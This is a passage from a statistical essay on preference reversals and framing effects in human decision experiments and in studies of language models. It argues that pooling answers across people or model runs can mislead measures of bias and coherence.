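This person always chooses the safe bet. But if they price the two bets on separate occasions, they have a one-in-four chance of pricing the safe bet at £2 in a cautious mood and the long shot at £3 in a bold one. They will then seem to have reversed their preference, though the opposite reversal never happens.

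The paper also shows that a common way of counting reversals can mislead. Researchers often report how many of the people who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher, and how many of those who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher, each as a percentage. Suppose everyone chooses the safe bet 20 percent of the time and, independently, prices it higher 20 percent of the time. The two rates are then 80 and 20 percent, which looks like a strong bias even though the two kinds of reversal are equally common, each making up 16 percent of all cases.

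It is better to compare the two kinds of reversal as shares of all cases. The difference between these shares equals the probability of choosing the safe bet minus the probability of pricing it higher. The two probabilities can differ even for a person who maximizes expected utility in every mood. In theory, such a person might choose the safe bet half the time but price it higher only about an eighth of the time.

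But that would require a very strange mix of moods. In simulations with more ordinary attitudes to risk, the two probabilities always differed by less than 20 percentage points, and usually by less than 10. With the differences limited to plausible sizes, random preferences could not explain any of five sets of results, including those of Lichtenstein and Slovic and of Grether and Plott. This conclusion depends on what counts as plausible, because without the limits the model fit some of the data perfectly.

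Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, give chance a larger role. They had 60 people make 90 decisions each. In some rounds, participants named a dollar price for a bet, as in the classic experiments. In others, they started with cash and named the chance of winning a prize that would make them willing to give up the cash. Collins and James then fitted a model of partly random choice to each person and compared its predictions with the reversals they observed:

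| | Chose the safe bet but valued the long shot more | Chose the long shot but valued the safe bet more |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar answers, observed | 45% | 3% |
| Dollar answers, predicted | 21% | 20% |
| Probability answers, observed | 17% | 10% |
| Probability answers, predicted | 23% | 10% |

The model does fairly well when people answer in probabilities. When they answer in dollars, it predicts about the same number of reversals in each direction, so it misses the bias. Chance seems to produce some of the reversals, while asking for dollars makes them more common in one direction than the other.

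Collins and James found that when people answered in probabilities, they showed fewer reversals, but their valuations were less consistent with one another. They checked this by testing, for example, whether people ranked a bet above a version of it with worse odds. Fewer reversals mean only that the valuations match the choices better, so they don't show that people became more coherent.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, also allowed for random choice and found that people's choices and valuations were each quite regular, but that the two tasks seemed to involve different mental processes. If noise alone explained the reversals, choices and valuations should agree apart from random variation. The evidence therefore favors a real effect of the method, with noise adding reversals in both directions.

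### What a speaker's choice of words conveys

Two statements can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the two wordings support the same conclusions about whatever matters to the choice.

In one experiment on how speakers choose words, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had one with five black sides and one white. Among people who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83 percent of those whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36 percent of those whose die had five. Speakers tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they expected.

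A listener can work backward from this habit. Suppose you hear that a die "came up black three out of six times", and you had thought the two kinds of die equally likely. The probability that black is the rare color is now

0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70

If you had heard that the die came up white three times, the probability would be only about 0.21. The two statements describe the same rolls, but drawing the same conclusion from both would be unreasonable.

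Such inferences can produce a framing effect. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, described a basketball player as having made 40 percent of his shots or missed 60 percent. People who read about shots made rated the player as more valuable and tended to guess that typical players made fewer shots. The researchers then gave new participants the same description of the player, with both figures, and one of these guesses about typical players. The difference in ratings reappeared. The original framing effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to guess.

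The disease problem is harder to explain this way. Both programs are described in the same frame, so we would need to know why a speaker who talks about saving lives seems to recommend the sure one. Sher and McKenzie gave people neutral descriptions of both programs and asked them to describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81 percent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But people usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, so these results don't show what listeners should infer from the standard wording. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether such hints matter in risky choices, and in 2025 McKenzie and colleagues still considered the question open.

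A hint is a good reason to switch only if it gives the listener relevant information. At least 63 percent of students switched in the marble lotteries, but both versions listed every probability and payment, so a hint about the speaker's opinion could not make the worse lottery pay more.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

People may also read the wording differently from researchers. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, the two sure programs differ. The first saves between 200 and 600 people, while the second saves at most 200. Someone who reads them this way can sensibly take the sure program in the first version and gamble in the second.

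Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, describes an experiment from 2014 that tested this. Participants chose between two plans for 600 people in a war-torn region, and then said what they took the number in the sure plan to mean. Some read the usual wording. Others read a version that stated both outcomes, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". They interpreted the number as follows:

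| Meaning | Usual wording | Both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|
| At least | 64% | 24% |
| Exactly | 30% | 59% |
| At most | 6% | 17% |

With the usual wording, only the people who read the number as "at least" showed the standard framing effect, while those who read it as exact showed none. Overall, 76 percent chose the plan that was better under their own interpretation. When both outcomes were stated, the framing effect disappeared.

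These results fit Mandel's explanation but don't prove it. People gave their interpretations after choosing, so some may have picked a meaning that justified their choice. Only a minority read the number as exact, which makes it easier to miss an effect among them. Stating both outcomes makes the number exact, but it also tells everyone about both survivors and deaths, which weakens the frame.

Adding the word "exactly" is a cleaner test. In another of Mandel's experiments, 58 percent of people took the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 26 percent did when they read about deaths. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people in each group, this reduction could easily be due to chance.

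Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group. Their blog post *Exactly* (2013) reports that a strong framing effect remained even with the word "exactly". It also reports data from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who uses this word in a yearly classroom version. Over two years, with 250 students, 63 percent chose to save exactly 200 people for sure, but only 25 percent chose to let exactly 400 die. If the students read "exactly" literally, at least 38 percent of them would switch for some other reason.

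In another objection, McKenzie and colleagues point out that framing effects also occur with gambles for money, where people are unlikely to read a sure gain or loss as a minimum. Mandel's explanation may account for some people's switches in the disease problem, but not for framing effects in general.

A misreading seems to explain part of the framing effect in the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In the original wording, 10 of 100 surgery patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year, and 66 have died by five years. The last figure includes the earlier deaths. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) asked Italian students to explain their choices, and some had added the three figures and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes surgery look worse, although surgery has fewer deaths after five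 years, 66 compared with 78.

In this study, 81 percent of students chose surgery when they read about survival, but only 20 percent did when they read about deaths. In a second study, Macchi and Zulato listed the deaths as 10, then "22 more" and "34 more", and the framing effect disappeared. The students misled by the original wording had made a factual mistake. Someone who consistently wants the treatment with fewer deaths will choose differently if one wording leads them to miscount.

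### What would show that one person is incoherent

Researchers could also ask people whether they regard their own switch as an error. Kahneman and Tversky wrote, without giving figures, that people who see their conflicting answers to the disease problem still wish to be consistent. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Frisch found in 1993 that 69 percent of switchers in one experiment, and 47 percent in another, thought they should have treated the two versions the same. McKenzie and colleagues asked people to rate how reasonable it was to answer the versions differently, from −3 to 3. Switchers gave an average of 1.3 and everyone else 0.1, and reading arguments on both sides hardly changed these ratings.

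People can be wrong about whether their choices make sense, so their approval doesn't prove that the choices are coherent. But someone who agrees that the wording shouldn't matter and still lets it change their choice has broken a rule they accept.

A convincing test of one person would need many answers. Suppose researchers give someone each version of the disease problem 20 times over several months, mixed with other problems. The person chooses the sure program 18 times when reading about lives saved and 6 times when reading about deaths. If the answers are roughly independent, this gap is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The researchers could rule out misreading by asking how many people would live and die under each program, and rule out hints from the choice of wording by letting the person watch a coin toss decide it.

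Researchers could rule out ties and incomplete preferences by changing the number of people saved and linking the choices. Suppose the person starts with a program that saves 220 people for sure. When the researchers describe it as 380 deaths, the person trades it for the original gamble. When the researchers then describe the choice in terms of lives saved, the person trades the gamble for a program that saves 180 for sure, which is 40 fewer than the first program, and gets nothing in return. If the person makes both trades repeatedly, while understanding the numbers and agreeing that saving 220 people is better than saving 180, incoherence is the best explanation.

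## How studies compare one language model with a pool of people

A researcher can ask a language model the same question many times, but few people would sit through a test that long. Studies that compare models with people therefore tend to have many answers from each model but only group percentages for the people.

Five studies differ in their use of human data. Two collected new data. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave money gambles to 20 models and 360 people, and Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave stories about risk to six models and 198 students. Two others used published results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compared twelve models with the most common human answers in classic experiments, and Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and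 Refusal*, compared one model's framing effect with a single human figure. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, tested 82 models and no people.

| Study | One human data point | One AI data point |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Share of a group choosing an option | Share of one model's 10 runs choosing it |
| Bini and colleagues | Most common answer in an earlier experiment | One run, often answering two versions together |
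| Chandramouli and Gernand | One student's decision on a topic seen in one wording | One run with one wording |
| Bose | Difference between two groups, about 0.50 | Difference between two sets of about 160 runs |
| Wang and Zhang | None | One run, pooled with those of other models |

No row has the same kind of data point on both sides.

### Decisiveness and frame consistency

Ge and colleagues used three pairs of options, such as an 80 percent chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. Each pair had a loss version, such as an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000 or a sure loss of $3,500. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they asked for, and whether the model read the probabilities or a list of past payoffs. They asked every model each of the resulting 324 questions ten times. Each person answered six questions, and in their analysis they treated the 360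 people as "a single population distribution over choices".

Let p be the share of answers that favor a given option, whether the answers come from runs of a model or from a group of people. Two of the scores are

decisiveness = average of max(p, 1 − p)

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

where the averages are over questions. The score for order consistency works in a similar way, by subtracting the average change in p when the options trade places.

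The models formed two clusters, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like someone who always maximizes the expected payoff. Their correlations with this idealized chooser ranged from 0.86 to 1, while those of conversational models were below 0.5. Conversational models' choices also depended more on the order of the options, whether the models were asked for an explanation, and whether the options involved gains or losses. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. The researchers found the clusters by comparing the models with one another and with the idealized chooser, so this finding doesn't depend on human data.

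The human pool was less decisive than the models, but the order of the options and the change from gains to losses had little effect on it, as with the reasoning models.

Pooling alone could produce this combination. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people always choose A and the other 40 always choose B. Each person would score 1 on decisiveness, but the pool would score 0.6. A model that chose A in six out of ten runs would also score 0.6, although its own answers vary from run to run.

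Consistency scores err in the opposite direction. In a true frame, a consistent person should choose the same option both times. If 30 of the 100 people switch from A to B and another 30 switch from B to A, the percentages don't change, so the pool scores a perfect 1 even though only 40 people are consistent. In Ge and colleagues' task, the formula counts opposite choices for gains and losses as consistent, so the same cancellation happens if 30 people gamble both times and another 30 take the sure amount both times.

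In general, a pool can never be more decisive or less consistent than its average member, because opposite preferences cancel out. Pooling therefore makes people look less decisive and more consistent than they are, and the human pool differed from the conversational models in the same way. People might really differ from the models in that direction, but we can't tell from the pooled scores by how much.

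Having only ten runs per question pushes the models' scores the other way. A model that flipped a fair coin on every run would have a true decisiveness of 0.5 and a true frame consistency of 1. With ten runs per question, it would score on average about 0.62 for decisiveness and 0.82 for frame consistency. Ge and colleagues report that raising the number of runs to 50 made little difference to their results, so the small number of runs is probably the smaller problem.

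### A frame that changes the outcomes

The frame consistency score has another problem, which would remain even if the researchers had calculated it for each person. Losing $3,500 is not the same outcome as winning $3,500, so the two versions are not frames of one choice. Here is how the formula scores four people who always answer the same way:

| Choice for gains | Choice for losses | Frame consistency |
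|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 |

The person in the first row maximizes the expected payoff. The person in the second row shows the reflection effect and also gets a perfect score. The person in the third row dislikes risk whether they stand to win or lose. That preference can be coherent, but this person scores zero.

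Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed much less sensitive to gain-loss framing than conversational models. The result is poor evidence that people resist framing or that conversational models are sensitive to it. If many people in the pool avoided risks with gains and took them with losses, the formula would count this as consistency. A conversational model could get a low score just because it is cautious in both versions.

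### Reading a divided group as a random person

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory to each model and to the human pool, as if the pool were one chooser. In this version, the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is the value the chooser places on an option and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. When β is near zero, the chooser is in effect flipping a coin. For choices with stated probabilities, the human pool had a β of 96 for gains and 0.01 for losses. The paper concludes that people are far less consistent with losses than with gains, and describes GPT-4.1 as resembling them in being essentially random with losses.

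But a population in which half the people always gamble and half never do would also produce a β near zero. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 189, so the data are barely enough to establish the difference between gains and losses even for the pool.

The measure of how closely a model resembles people has a similar weakness. Ge and colleagues correlated each model's choice shares with those of the human pool. The highest correlation for a frontier model was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and they concluded that neither kind of model is particularly similar to people. But we also need to know how well one person's answers correlate with the pool's. Suppose 60 percent of people choose A on half the questions and 40 percent choose A on the other half. If one person answers each question once, choosing A with those same probabilities, their answers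 will have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the pool's choice shares. A typical person may therefore score lower on this measure than Claude Haiku 4.5.

The paper's limitations section mentions aggregation, including Simpson's paradox, but only in relation to combining experimental conditions, not people. If each person's six questions were the three pairs in both versions, the researchers already have the data to calculate a score for each person.

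### Matching the majority

Bini and colleagues asked each model 16 questions, 100 times each. Six questions are about preferences, and ten are about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. An answer counts as rational if it fits expected utility theory and the correct use of evidence. It counts as human-like if it is irrational and matches the most common human behavior. All remaining answers count as "other".

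One of the preference questions is a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. In one, you have received $1,000 and must choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, you have received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The problems frame the same choice differently, since in both the sure option leaves you $1,500 richer and the gamble leaves you either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. In the 1979 paper, 84 percent of respondents took the sure gain, but 69 percent gambled to avoid the sure loss.

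Kahneman and Tversky gave the two problems to different groups, one of 70 people and one of 68, so no participant gave the pair of answers that Bini and colleagues call human-like. Bini and colleagues write, however, that the same participants answered both problems, and that a participant who made both majority choices clearly violated expected utility theory. This is a clear case of the ecological fallacy, because it attributes a pattern across two groups to individuals.

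The mistake may do little harm in this case. If the two percentages are accurate, between 53 and 69 percent of people would make both majority choices, so the pattern would describe most people. But sampling error could bring the lower figure below 50 percent.

The shopping problem is more doubtful. Tversky and Kahneman asked in 1981 whether people would drive to another store to save $5 on a calculator. They would if the calculator cost $15, according to 68 percent of one group, but only 29 percent of another group would make the same trip for a calculator that cost $125. The other item in the purchase, a jacket, made the total bill the same. These figures imply that between 39 and 68 percent of people would make the trip for the cheap calculator and not for the expensive one. Bini and colleagues count that pair of answers as human-like, but it might describe a minority. (They also shortened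 the drive from 20 minutes to 5 to allow for inflation.)

With this scoring rule, a model can score as more human-like than people do. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the majority answers to the problems from 1979 in all 100 runs. In a sample of 100 people, we would expect at most about 69 to do so. The models matched the majority on each problem but did not reproduce the disagreement among people.

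Adding up results across questions makes this problem worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, the highest total among the four leading models in the study. If 65 percent of people gave the majority answer to each question, and their answers to different questions were independent, only about 32 percent of people would match the majority on five or more.

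The rational category also requires more than coherence. Llama 3 70B took the sure option every time in both of the 1979 problems, which counts as rational. Someone who gambled both times would be just as coherent, since their choices agree across the two frames, but Bini and colleagues would put them in the "other" category. Always taking the sure option, as Llama did, would also have scored zero for frame consistency on Ge and colleagues' choice between a sure $3,500 and a gamble, where the loss version changes the outcomes.

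Bini and colleagues put both versions of the problem in a single prompt and told the model to treat them as completely separate, so they know which pair of answers each model gave. Kahneman and Tversky's data can't show this for people. But the closest human comparison is with people who see both versions together, and they often make their second answer match their first. A model that gives conflicting answers within one prompt may therefore be less coherent than people in the same position, even though it matches the majority answers of people who saw only one version.

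The comparison is sounder for questions that have a correct answer. If 80 percent of people get a probability question wrong, each person in that 80 percent has made a mistake, and researchers don't need to combine answers from different groups to show it. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. The paper's main finding is that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs, and the part about beliefs is better supported.

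### When the topic changes with the frame

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four stories in which 600 units of something are at risk. The sure option saves a third of them, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. For the models, the researchers described every story both as a gain and as a loss, and ran each version 30 times. When the models had no further information, they chose the sure option this often:

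| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

All six models were more than a year old when the researchers ran them in November 2026, and none used a reasoning step before answering. The gaps may therefore be weak evidence about newer models that do.

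The 198 students saw each story in only one wording. The stories about an outbreak threatening 600 people and about a $600,000 reserve fund were always worded as gains. The stories about a storm threatening city equipment and about a wildfire threatening a forest were always worded as losses, and always came last. Suppose a student chose to save 200 people for certain and later gambled with 600 hectares of forest. Those choices don't show that the wording made the student inconsistent, because the student may take fewer risks with lives than with trees.

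Students could open up to four information cards about the options before choosing, and the reported gap of 19 points covers only decisions they made after opening one card or none. This group contains 112 decisions with gain wording and 213 with loss wording, because students opened fewer cards in the later stories. The two percentages behind the 19-point gap therefore come partly from different students. Across all 792 decisions, students took the sure option 67 percent of the time with gain wording and 56 percent with loss wording, a gap of 11 points.

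Because the researchers didn't randomly assign the wording of each story, a difference between the topics could account for the whole gap, even if the wording influenced no student. Chandramouli and Gernand call the human comparison exploratory and decline to compare the students' 19-point gap with the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points. Concluding from these figures that models are more biased than people would go further than they do.

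The models' averages can also mislead by hiding differences between topics. When GPT-4.1 could open two, three or four cards, its gap averaged about 7 points across the four topics, but it was about 27 points on the outbreak and almost zero on the other three. The model took the sure option 73 percent of the time when the outbreak text said that 400 people would die, and almost always in every other version.

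Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting how often a model's answer changes between matched prompts. Chandramouli and Gernand report that Zhang and colleagues did this in 2026 with requests for advice on high-stakes decisions. Across seven models, describing the same probability as a gain or a loss changed the kind of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than between opposite recommendations.

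### One human number and several model numbers

Bose measures framing by subtracting the share who choose the sure option with loss wording from the share who choose it with gain wording. The human baseline is about 0.50, which is the difference between the 72 and 22 percent in the original disease problem. Bose wanted to find out whether models respond to the problem itself or reproduce a result they have read about, so the study varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the story was familiar. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the effects were:

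| Prompt | Original disease story | Invented story |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name the experiment | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Names the experiment | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Names it and describes the model as skeptical and independent-minded | −0.32 | −0.46 |

Depending on the row, the model is almost unaffected by the frame, more affected than the human groups, or affected in the opposite direction. None of these numbers is the obvious one to compare with 0.50, though the first row is probably the closest match to the 1981 procedure, since nobody told those students they were in a framing experiment. Bose reports a profile of results for each effect instead of one bias score, which seems wise given how much the results vary.

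A larger gap also doesn't mean that more individuals would switch. When the prompt named the experiment and used the disease story, the model took the sure option in 99.4 percent of runs with gain wording and 37.5 percent with loss wording. If we paired each gain run with a loss run, the answers would differ in 62 or 63 percent of pairs, because the first figure is so close to 100 that few pairs could switch in the unexpected direction. The human gap is smaller, but anywhere from 50 to 94 percent of people could switch, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the model or the average person is more consistent.

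Bose does warn about using runs of the same model as the population. Another experiment in the study asked each run to state a preference and estimate how many others shared it. The "others" were other runs of the same model, which agreed with one another far more than people do, so the estimates looked too low, whereas people usually overestimate how many others agree with them. Bose treats this reversal as an artifact rather than a finding about the model, and recommends comparing the estimates with an outside population.

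### Pooling the models as well

Wang and Zhang gave their models a survival game in which anyone who chooses A survives, but anyone who chooses B survives only if at least half of all people choose B. They worded the game in two ways. The first describes the reader's own survival. The second describes B-choosers dying if most people choose A, and everyone surviving if most people choose B. Each of the 82 models answered each wording 20 times, giving 1,640 answers per wording. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of their answers to the first wording and 68.8 percent of their answers to the second, a difference of 64.5 percentage points.

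These totals count refusals and unusable answers as answers that did not choose B. Without them, the effect is 72 points. The choice of how to weight the models matters less. Giving each of the 11 families of models equal weight changes the effect only from 64.5 to 64 points, although the families differ widely:

| Family | Models | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording | Gap in points |
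|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 62 |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 10 |

Changing your answer when the wording changes may still be coherent in this game, because whether to choose B depends on what you expect other people to do, and they may be reading the same words. A wording that mentions everyone surviving gives you a reason to expect more people to choose B, which makes choosing B less dangerous and more likely to help. A cleaner test would fix the share of other people who choose B, for instance by saying that 60 percent already have.

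Even if the two wordings were equivalent in every relevant way, most of the family figures would have the same ambiguity as figures from a human pool. All three Mistral models almost certainly reversed, because every usable answer to the first wording was A and every answer to the second was B. DeepSeek's percentages of 25 and 35 are compatible with anywhere from 10 to 60 percent of answers changing between wordings, although Wang and Zhang call it the least sensitive family because its gap is only 10 points. One DeepSeek model could have moved strongly toward B while another moved away from it. Separate counts for the three models would show whether this happened.

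## Whether repeated runs of one model count as one chooser

A researcher can also commit the ecological fallacy when studying a model. Suppose a model takes the sure option in 72 percent of its runs when the problem describes lives saved, and in 22 percent when it describes deaths. Each run includes only one version of the problem, so no single run has to be inconsistent. The two percentages show an inconsistency only if we treat the separate runs as one chooser.

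This matters to users because they normally get one answer from one run and can't see how often other runs would give a different one. If a model recommends surgery in 60 percent of its runs, it will advise about six in ten patients to have surgery and the rest not to.

### The case for treating runs as a population

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that one model's answers can look like the votes of a divided group. Models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and developers then train them on feedback from many annotators. The result may be what the paper calls a "parliament of thoughts", in which different rankings, each consistent in itself, produce different answers. They mean only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that anyone has found the rankings inside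 them.

In four tasks, seven open models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair repeatedly, with four versions of the instructions and with the items in both orders.

The first question was whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. Suppose each item has a fixed score, and the model compares two items by adding an independent random error to each score and picking the higher total. If the errors always come from the same distribution, the choices must obey strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the more frequent of those two results. The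 snack choices described earlier broke this rule.

Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by their average share of wins. For every three items in that order, they calculated

shortfall = max(max(p_AB, p_BC) − p_AC, 0)

where p_AB is the share of answers that favor A over B. They then averaged the shortfalls. Chance alone produces some shortfall, so they simulated 1,000 data sets in which an item's probability of winning depended only on the gap between the two items' average shares of wins. The real shortfalls were larger than chance would explain. This was true for every model and task, even when the researchers looked only at answers to one version of the instructions with the items in one order.

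In one example, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture model, which produces each answer in three steps:

1. Draw one of up to five rankings. Ranking k has probability π_k.
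2. With probability α_k, ignore the ranking and flip a coin. (Models sometimes refuse to choose in hard moral cases, or say they are picking at random.)
3. Otherwise, compare the two items' scores in that ranking, θ_ik and θ_jk. The item with the higher score is more likely to win, especially if the gap is large.

The probability of choosing item i over item j is therefore

Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))]

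To summarize how many rankings a model needs, Chawla and colleagues calculate exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). This equals 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two rankings have equal weight. A 90–10 split gives about 1.4. These were the results, with asterisks where the fitting procedure had trouble settling on an answer:

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
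| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooled people | 2.57 | – | – | – |

In the human data on moral dilemmas, the largest ranking had 59 percent of the weight and protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, protected doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had a single ranking that resembled the first of these. The human figure of 2.57 describes a pool of people, so GPT-OSS's figure of 3.86 doesn't show that the model is more divided than a typical person.

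### How literally to take the rankings

The numbers in the table are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the values close to 5 are doubtful. The measure also depends only on the rankings' weights, so two almost identical rankings with equal weight would count as 2.

A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models clearly had more than one ranking of cities by population, even though population is a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, which is actually 19th, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion.

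A bigger problem for the theory is that Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the moral dilemmas slightly more than GPT-OSS 20B did. The typical excess shortfall was 3.3 points for Gemma 4 and 2.6 for GPT-OSS, yet the mixture model assigned Gemma 4 one ranking and GPT-OSS nearly four. A mixture of rankings therefore doesn't seem to explain Gemma 4's violations.

When the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture model predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. It helped most with half-lives and moral dilemmas. It helped little or not at all with jokes, although five of the seven AI models supposedly had more than one ranking of them.

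Chawla and colleagues name two rival explanations. One is that the model compares people on several dimensions. For example, it might compare two people by occupation if their jobs differ sharply, and otherwise by age. Even a single fixed rule like this can produce cycles.

The other is correlated noise. Some items in the moral task differ only in whether the person is crossing legally. Suppose a model would sacrifice an athlete crossing illegally rather than one crossing legally 95 percent of the time, the legal crosser rather than an executive 55 percent of the time, and the illegal crosser rather than the executive 60 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 95 percent in the last comparison. But one ranking can explain all three figures if how readily the model sacrifices athletes varies from run to run, because that variation affects both athletes equally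 and cancels out when the model compares them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings. If the noise is symmetric, however, it can't produce a true majority cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

Even if the mixture model fits, a run may not be like a member of a population. The mixture model draws a new ranking for every comparison, while a person with fixed preferences keeps the same one. Suppose a language model has three equally likely rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, as the apartment hunters did. If each run kept one ranking throughout, no run would produce a cycle. If a run drew a new ranking for each question, a third of the runs that answered all three questions would produce one. Chawla and colleagues put each pair to the language model separately, so we can't tell from their data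 which case applies.

### Studies that find one consistent chooser

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports a more favorable result for ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old models. The models chose between two gambles in each of 60,000 trials, with no memory of earlier trials. For each model, set of gambles and way of displaying them, Song and colleagues compared two accounts of transitive choice with one that allowed any choice percentages. The first transitive account requires that majority choices form no cycle, and the second requires that a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices.

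Of the 600 tests, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved models that Meta had tuned to chat or follow instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture account usually fit best.

This doesn't contradict Chawla and colleagues, because their rule is stricter and a mixture of transitive rankings can break it. A model could also pass the Llama tests while ignoring the gambles. Song and colleagues combined the two orders in which they presented each pair, so a model that always picked whichever gamble came first would score 50 percent on every pair, which would satisfy both accounts.

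Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew a much bolder conclusion from choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They tested 23 models and again combined both orders. They assumed that the value of outcome x varies around an average μ_x with variance σ²_x, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ²_x + σ²_y))

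where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fit improved as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in AI models as they grow.

Chawla and colleagues present their test as evidence against this approach, but the test doesn't quite refute it, because some outcomes' values can vary more than others'. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and only C's value varies, with a standard deviation of 2. Then A always beats B, B beats C 69 percent of the time, and A beats C 84 percent of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C every time, even though there is only one utility function. Majority cycles would be better evidence against the approach.

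A good fit isn't evidence of a single chooser, either. Mazeika and colleagues measured accuracy by whether their utility model predicted the more common answer to each question. If 70 percent of runs followed one ranking of the outcomes and 30 percent followed exactly the opposite ranking, the more common answer would always match the first. A single utility function would then score 100 percent, with no cycles, even though three runs in ten gave the opposite answer to every question.

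Some researchers still assume one utility function. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fitting one to a set of economic choice tasks, while allowing for errors and occasional random choices. This is reasonable as a summary, but it treats as imperfect decision-making any disagreement that a mixture model would attribute to competing preferences.

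### Inconsistencies that neither view explains

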